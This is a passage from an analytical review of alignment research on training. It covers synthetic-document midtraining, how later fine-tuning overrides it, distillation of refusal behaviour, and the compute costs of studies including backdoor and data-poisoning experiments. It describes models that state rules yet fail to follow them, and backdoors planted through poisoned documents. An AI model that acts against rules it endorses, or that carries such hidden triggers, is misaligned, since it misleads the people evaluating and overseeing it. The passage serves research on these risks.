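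Anthropic's first set of stories was about a twenty-fourth the size of OpenAI's set, so the quantity of text can't be the whole reason for OpenAI's disappointing result. What the documents describe may matter more. Anthropic's described one character in detail, while OpenAI's each worked through a choice from a test question. The models and the rest of their training also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

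Targeted post-training was also very effective. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of chat in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Average misconduct across three test scenarios fell from 22% to about 1%. The starting models and measures differ, so this result can't be compared directly with the results from adding documents. It still gives some idea of how adding documents compares with post-training aimed at the same risks, which Tice and colleagues didn't test. Anthropic's researchers recommend using both methods. Documents worked better than the same material rewritten as chat for teaching a model what the constitution contains.

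### How easily does later training override the documents?

The case for adding documents late is strongest when they answer a question that post-training leaves open, as in Li and colleagues' model-spec midtraining. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where such midtraining stops working.

The experiments used open base models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters and between one million and one billion tokens of midtraining, half of it synthetic documents and half ordinary text. The documents had no effect on a model with four billion parameters at any dose tested, up to 50 million tokens.

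In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter that sets out which crews qualify and whose turn it is. The other describes dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. After general instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter is also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive. They then tested the models on assignments where following the charter and maximising profit require different crews.

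The table gives the results for the largest model, with 190 million tokens of midtraining. For the last column, the researchers replaced 2% of the examples with ones that follow the opposite motive.

| Documents in midtraining | Choice measured | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | Picks the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

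Just 164 examples were enough to reverse the charter model's behaviour. The paper gives their total length as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but by either figure the midtraining text was at least 2,000 times as long.

This result is understandable, because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well. The 164 were therefore the only evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive to follow, and they came in the same format as the test. The same reasoning may explain why clean text doesn't dilute a backdoor. But the result is a serious problem for developers, because large post-training datasets probably contain some examples that reward the wrong thing.

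In conversation, the charter models trained with and without the 164 contrary examples showed equal knowledge of the rules and endorsed them at about the same rate. But the model trained with those examples mostly didn't follow the rules, while the other did. A model's stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of what it will do, which is a reason for caution about tests that only ask a model to choose between two described actions.

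Baines and colleagues then tested whether documents can teach rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrates. Every fine-tuning example now followed the charter, but they used only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five whether or not they had been trained on the charter documents. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

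Part of that gain came from worked examples inside the documents. When the researchers replaced those examples with plain descriptions of dispatchers following the two clauses, the gain shrank in both models. This matters because developers hope that documents will cover situations nobody can demonstrate in advance. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on four of the language's unusual rules made the models less likely to follow four others that they had only read about.

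The effect also depended on the method of post-training. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew. For the reinforcement learning tests, the researchers needed a model that could already reason, so they midtrained a base model and added the resulting parameter changes to the public assistant version of the same model. This "grafting" also avoids repeating the assistant's post-training.

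Most of these results come from one training run per condition, and the setting is artificial. This charter appears only in the synthetic documents, whereas ordinary pretraining text contains plenty about saving money. That may be why contrary examples overturned the charter more completely than they overturned the profit motive. The rest of the corpus would give much more support to documents about honesty or kindness.

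The experiment is compatible with Anthropic's success if late documents mainly strengthen what post-training already teaches. Anthropic's later training reinforces the constitution, whereas the 164 examples trained the model away from the charter. Baines and colleagues cite a similar pattern in *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), which found gains in several settings, but smaller gains when a model had to resist pressure or handle conflict after fine-tuning. They also cite *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), in which midtraining influenced what models learned from later training, but the results depended on training settings and on cues in the context.

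### Copying safety from another model

Late training can also use a model that someone else has pretrained for safety. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the 1.7-billion-parameter model released by Maini and colleagues as a teacher and tried to transfer its durable refusals to ordinary models.

Their method is on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own response to a prompt from the safety-pretraining data. At each position l in that response, the researchers compare the student's probabilities for the next token, p_l, with the teacher's, q_l, and train the student to reduce

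Σ_l Σ_v p_l(v) · log(p_l(v) ÷ q_l(v)),

where v runs over the possible next tokens. This is the KL divergence between the two models, added up along the student's own text. If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, the teacher's probabilities at that point show it how to turn back. The full objective gives this term a weight of 0.7 and ordinary instruction training a weight of 0.3, which protects the student's general ability. Teacher and student sometimes divide text into tokens differently, and the researchers then compare groups of tokens that cover the same stretch of text.

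The test measures how often a model complies with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, as in Maini and colleagues' experiments. After post-training, the teacher complied 0.8% of the time.

| Student | With ordinary safety post-training | With distillation | Share of the gap to the teacher closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 14.2% | 5.2% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 18.7% | 11.6% | 40% |
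| Llama 3, 8 billion | 16.7% | 11.9% | 30% |

The benefit is partial, and it was smaller for the two Llama models. They are larger than the teacher and from a different model family, so the experiment can't show whether size or family weakened the transfer.

In the smallest student, the improvement needed both a safety-pretrained teacher and corrections to the student's own writing. Compliance was still 15.8% when the teacher had only ordinary safety post-training, and 15.5% when the student trained on text written by the safety-pretrained teacher instead of its own.

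When Shang and colleagues replaced at least a fifth of the mathematics data with harmful answers, the distilled student was no safer than a model with ordinary safety post-training, while the teacher remained much safer than both. So this kind of late training reproduced some of the teacher's resistance to accidental damage, but little of its resistance to deliberate attack.

The teacher was a weak model, scoring close to chance on two of the multiple-choice tests of general ability. Shang and colleagues say safety pretraining may have caused this. Maini and colleagues found almost no loss in a more closely matched comparison, so the weakness probably comes from other differences between the teacher and the ordinary models. The students still gained safety from a teacher far less capable than themselves, and their own general ability either hardly changed or improved.

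### Can late training imitate text a model never saw?

Late-stage runs are a good way to test what a set of documents adds to a particular base model. Different versions can start from the same checkpoint, so chance differences in pretraining don't affect the comparison. With the compute for one full run, a group could instead compare dozens of document sets or repeat each test with several seeds. The results may still depend on the checkpoint used.

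Late training can't reproduce the removal of text from pretraining data, because it starts from a model that has already learned from that text. Training an ordinary base model on aligned documents can't show how it would have behaved if it had never read about Skynet, and a model trained late to avoid hazardous biology may still have that knowledge in its parameters.

Distillation comes closest to getting around this. In a second experiment, Shang and colleagues used one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models as the teacher and Zephyr 7B, an ordinary model trained without removing biology text, as the student. They compared the result with a version of Zephyr treated with the unlearning method RMU. The table shows scores on the fill-in biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

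| Model | Before mathematics fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% |
| Zephyr distilled from the filtered teacher | 31.3% | 32.0% |

The distilled model's score stayed low where the RMU model recovered much of what it had apparently lost. But the distilled model scored six points above chance, so it still had some knowledge that its teacher lacked. It also lost more general ability than the RMU model, averaging 51% on four benchmarks compared with 57%.

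Mathematics fine-tuning is also an easier test than training on dual-use biology papers, which O'Brien and colleagues did but Shang and colleagues did not try on the distilled model. If the distilled model's score rose within a few hundred steps of training on those papers, that would suggest the knowledge had been in the model all along. If the score took as long to recover as that of a model that had never seen the papers, distillation could spare other developers the cost of filtering and pretraining again, though someone would still have to pretrain the first filtered model.

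## What did the experiments cost, and how far are they from a frontier training run?

Late-stage training and distillation are cheap only because somebody has already paid for a full pretraining run. The table compares six studies in which researchers trained models from scratch. Figures marked E are estimates, and the researchers published the rest.

| Study | Largest model | Its training tokens | Runs | Seeds | FLOP for its run | FLOP in total | Money |
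|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, 2023 | 124 million | 3.32 billion | 18 full, 30 partial (E) | 1 (E) | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ (E) | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ (E) | $80–$180 (E) |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 4 pretraining, 8 midtraining (E) | 1 (E) | 2.3 × 10²² (E) | 9.9 × 10²² (E) | $476,000 contract |
| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 72 | 3 | 2.0 × 10²² (E) | 2.5 × 10²³ (E) | $300,000–$670,000 (E) |
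| Rathi and Radford, 2026 | 1.8 billion | 36 billion (E) | At least 4 at this size (E) | 1 (E) | 3.9 × 10²⁰ (E) | At least 1.6 × 10²¹ (E) | At least $2,000–$4,000 (E) |
| Tice and colleagues, 2026 | 6.9 billion | 555 billion | 4 full, 1 midtraining (E) | 1 | 2.3 × 10²² (E) | 9.3 × 10²² (E) | $140,000–$250,000 (E) |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 51 (E) | 3 for the main poisoned models, otherwise 1 | 2.4 × 10²¹ (E) | 5.8 × 10²² (E) | $85,000–$145,000 (E) |

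All FLOP figures use 6ND so that they are comparable. O'Brien and colleagues' own count for one run, which includes recomputation, is about 40% higher. The totals leave out salaries, failed runs, fine-tuning attacks and the cheap late-stage versions that Tice and colleagues trained.

The dollar estimates use two prices from 2026. Tice and colleagues assumed $1.75 per GPU-hour, and *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* reports a rental price of $3.03 an hour for an H100. Newer chips can cost more. Maiwald and colleagues estimated about $50 for nearly ten hours on one H200, or roughly $5 an hour.

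At that price, the agent backdoor study would have cost about $240,000 instead of $85,000 to $145,000. Hu and colleagues list the training time and number of chips for every stage, so the study's hours are better documented than its price. If the runs on smaller corpora took proportionally less time, the 51 models took about 44,000 H200-hours of pretraining and 4,000 of post-training in total.

The same list shows why estimates for very small models tend to be too low. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100. Measured by 6ND, the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters ran at about 40% of that peak, while the one with 0.6 billion reached only 24%. Korbak and colleagues' models were a fifth the size of that smallest one, so repeating their work would probably cost several times the $80 to $180 in the table. Repeating their search over learning rates and batch sizes would add to that,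 but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of any study that trained models with several billion parameters.

### The poisoning study, step by step

The 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch used more compute than any other study in the table. The total follows from their model sizes and token counts. For the largest model, the calculation is

6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.03 × 10²² FLOP.

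Each of the eight combinations of model size and corpus size had nine runs.

| Model size | Training tokens | FLOP per run | FLOP for all runs at this size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 2.2, 4.3 or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ (27 runs) | 0.5% |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 2.4, 4.8 or 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²² (27 runs) | 6% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 5.3 × 10²² (9 runs) | 21% |
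| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.03 × 10²² | 1.83 × 10²³ (9 runs) | 72% |

The total is 2.52 × 10²³ FLOP, and nine of the 72 runs account for nearly three quarters of it.

Converting this to GPU-hours requires a realistic speed, which two of the other studies provide. By the 6ND count, O'Brien and colleagues got 1.45 × 10¹⁸ FLOP out of each H100-hour, and Tice and colleagues got about 1.14 × 10¹⁸ from similar chips. These speeds already allow for recomputation and waiting time. The 72 models would therefore take

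2.52 × 10²³ ÷ 1.45 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 174,000 H100-hours

at the faster speed, and about 221,000 at the slower one. Multiplying the lower figure by $1.75 and the higher by $3.03 gives a range of about $305,000 to $670,000. This is what the work would cost someone who rented the chips in 2026. A developer that owns its chips or rents them in bulk would pay a different price.

### Why the filtering contract has no price per model

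O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models and paid for all their pretraining under one $476,000 contract, an average of about $26,400 per model. That is less than the lowest estimate for a single full run, which would cost $27,400 for 15,632 GPU-hours at $1.75 an hour.

The division is wrong because the 18 releases required very different amounts of training. Four are checkpoints saved at the end of pretraining, before midtraining. Six are finished models to which the researchers added circuit breaking, a short post-training step. The remaining eight are complete base models, but several share a pretraining run and differ only in the last 50 billion tokens.

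Adding a model with a new midtraining mixture therefore takes about 1,400 GPU-hours, or $2,500 to $4,300 at the two rental prices. Adding one with a new pretraining filter requires a full run, which costs $27,000 to $47,000.

It is fairer to divide the cost of the contract by tokens. The four pretraining runs and eight midtraining runs used 2.4 trillion tokens in total, equivalent to about 4.4 full runs. That comes to $109,000 per full run, four times the first figure. This still isn't the price of a run, because the contract probably covered more than these runs. The contract is best understood as the price of a whole research programme at this scale.

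### Sizes, seeds or conditions

A group with a fixed budget can spend it on larger models, repeated runs or more kinds of intervention. The six groups chose differently, largely because they were asking different questions.

Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes to test whether the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model grows with its size. They could repeat every run because they tested only one behaviour and didn't need separate control models, since they could compare what each backdoored model wrote with and without the trigger.

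That doesn't work for a filter or for added documents about AI systems, because either may change everything a model writes, so those studies had to train separate control models. O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues both trained models of a single size and used their compute to compare different kinds of training text.

Rathi and Radford trained models at many sizes for little money by keeping them all small. The largest took only 8 chips. Working with small models meant asking a less direct question, with medicine standing in for hazardous knowledge. If medicine is a good substitute, the sweep gives much more information about trends with size than its cost would suggest.

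Repeating runs is often better value than training a bigger model. Suppose Souly and colleagues had used one seed instead of three. The compute saved, about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, could have paid for a larger model at each of the three amounts of poison. Under the Chinchilla ratio, compute is 120N², so each of these models could have had

N = √(5.6 × 10²² ÷ 120) ≈ 22 billion parameters.

Without any repeat runs, the study could have extended its size range only from 13 to 22 billion, and it could not have checked whether chance explained the differences between runs.

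Hu and colleagues' results show how much that check can matter. With the ordinary trigger and poison written as prose, the backdoor's success over 32 tries was as high as 30.6% among the smallest models and as low as 24.4% among the middle-sized ones. A group with one run at each size could have ended up with those two models and concluded that larger models were safer. The spread was wider before post-training, when the three largest models scored between 1.3% and 85.0%.

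Other behaviours may vary less. But these figures are a reason to be careful with single runs, and most of the comparisons in the filtering and AI-behaviour studies rest on single runs. Three seeds for all four main conditions of the AI-behaviour study would take

4 × 3 × 20,000 = 240,000 H100-hours,

or $420,000 to $727,000. That is slightly more than the estimate for all 72 poisoned models, so the compute for the poisoning study would have paid for most of a fully repeated version of this one.

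Since one model of each kind already exists, this would take eight more runs, costing $280,000 to $485,000. The effect of the aligned documents is large enough that repeating those runs is hardly necessary, and the money would be better spent on the smaller, more surprising results. Training only the unfiltered model and the model with misaligned documents on two more seeds each would test whether text about misbehaving AI systems really improves a model after post-training. Those four runs would cost $140,000 to $242,000.

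### The distance to a frontier model

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute from public information, put xAI's model Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was the largest published estimate as of September 2025. It is some 20,000 times one run at 6.9 billion parameters:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.3 × 10²² ≈ 22,000.

Matching Grok 4's compute by scaling parameters and training text equally would take about 150 times as much of each. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens would become one with about a trillion parameters trained on about 80 trillion tokens. Part of Grok 4's compute presumably went into reinforcement learning, so the gap in pretraining alone is probably somewhat smaller, but models released since Grok 4 may have used more compute.

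The gap has not closed steadily since 2023. The table compares runs from three of the studies with well-known models from the same year. Epoch AI estimated the compute for GPT-4, and Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1.

| Year | Alignment experiment | FLOP for its largest run | Frontier model | FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Korbak and colleagues | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 million |
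| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | 4.2 × 10²¹ | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 9,000 |
| 2025 | O'Brien and colleagues | 2.3 × 10²² | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 22,000 |

The first ratio exaggerates the progress, because Korbak and colleagues used a model that was very small even for 2023. Still, the experiments at first grew far faster than frontier models did. Between 2024 and 2025, the compute used in the largest experiment grew about fivefold and frontier compute grew about thirteenfold, so the ratio between them more than doubled. No single run in the 2026 studies in the table of costs used more than 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

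When a study finds a trend with model size, the gap to a frontier run depends on the range of sizes tested as well as the largest size. Souly and colleagues' standard models covered a 470-fold range of compute, and extending their result to Grok 4 means extrapolating over a further 25,000-fold increase. In the agent backdoor study, compute grew only about sevenfold across the three main sizes, and Grok 4 used about 200,000 times as much compute as the largest. A trend over a sevenfold range is very weak evidence of what happens at Grok 4's scale.

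Even a perfectly designed experiment at 6.9 billion parameters can't show whether an intervention works in a frontier model, but a direct test would be very expensive. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost $600 million to $1 billion at the two rental prices. A company that wanted a control for its next flagship model would have to spend roughly that much on a second model it didn't intend to sell. A company seems unlikely to do this just to measure the effect of a biology filter.

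Experiments could, however, be much larger than the published ones and still be far smaller than a full frontier run. Together, the six studies in the table of costs used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and about 1.6 times the training compute of GPT-3, a 2020 model. One per cent of Grok 4's compute would be enough for about 220 runs at the scale of O'Brien and colleagues, or for about twenty repeats of the whole 72-model poisoning study.

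A developer could also use that one per cent to train fewer, larger models. Under the Chinchilla ratio, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would train two models of about 140 billion parameters each, one with an intervention and one without. Each would be more than ten times the size of any model in the table, and the pair would cost a small fraction of what a flagship model costs. For the largest companies, then, limited compute alone doesn't explain why controlled experiments stop at 13 billion parameters.

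### Who supplied the compute

Korbak and colleagues ran the cheapest of the six studies on hardware from New York University's computing centre, and OpenAI gave them access to its models. Almost any university department could repeat work at this scale, even with several random seeds.

Experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters require a large cluster for days at a time. O'Brien and colleagues, at a non-profit research group and a government institute, had a commercial contract and used 128 H100s. Tice and colleagues got their compute from Lindley Lentati, Cambridge Inference and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, whose Isambard machine is publicly funded. Public machines make this work possible for small organisations, but a research group has to win an allocation first and then has little room for repeats.

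Anthropic presumably supplied the chips for the poisoning study's from-scratch experiments, since the paper credits their design and running to a researcher there, with advice from two colleagues. The researchers ran the much cheaper Pythia experiments on Baskerville, a publicly funded system at the University of Birmingham, and also thank the team behind Isambard. The agent backdoor study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme for outside researchers, which suggests that a developer provided the hardware for that study too.

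The expensive experiments, which used several model sizes and seeds, therefore came from teams with ties to a developer. This is no reason to distrust the results, which are unflattering to companies that train on web text. But it gives developers a strong influence over which questions get answered with repeated runs. It also makes independent checks harder. Repeating all 72 poisoning runs would take two months or more on the 128 H100s that O'Brien and colleagues used, and Souly and colleagues did not release code or data that might help an attacker.

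Releasing models openly can spread the cost among several groups. Tice and colleagues saved about 18,000 GPU-hours, or $32,000 to $55,000, by reusing O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining checkpoint. Tice and colleagues have also released their own models, synthetic documents and filtered training text. Hu and colleagues published their code, so another group could at least reproduce their smaller models without rebuilding the whole procedure.

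Repeating part of the poisoning study would also be much cheaper than repeating all of it. The 54 models with 600 million or 2 billion parameters make up three quarters of the runs but took only 6.5% of the compute. Training them again would cost about $20,000 to $44,000, less than a single run at 6.9 billion parameters. They include every run in which Souly and colleagues changed the amount of clean text at a fixed model size. A university group with a modest grant could therefore check the central claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage, though not whether it holds at 13 billion parameters.
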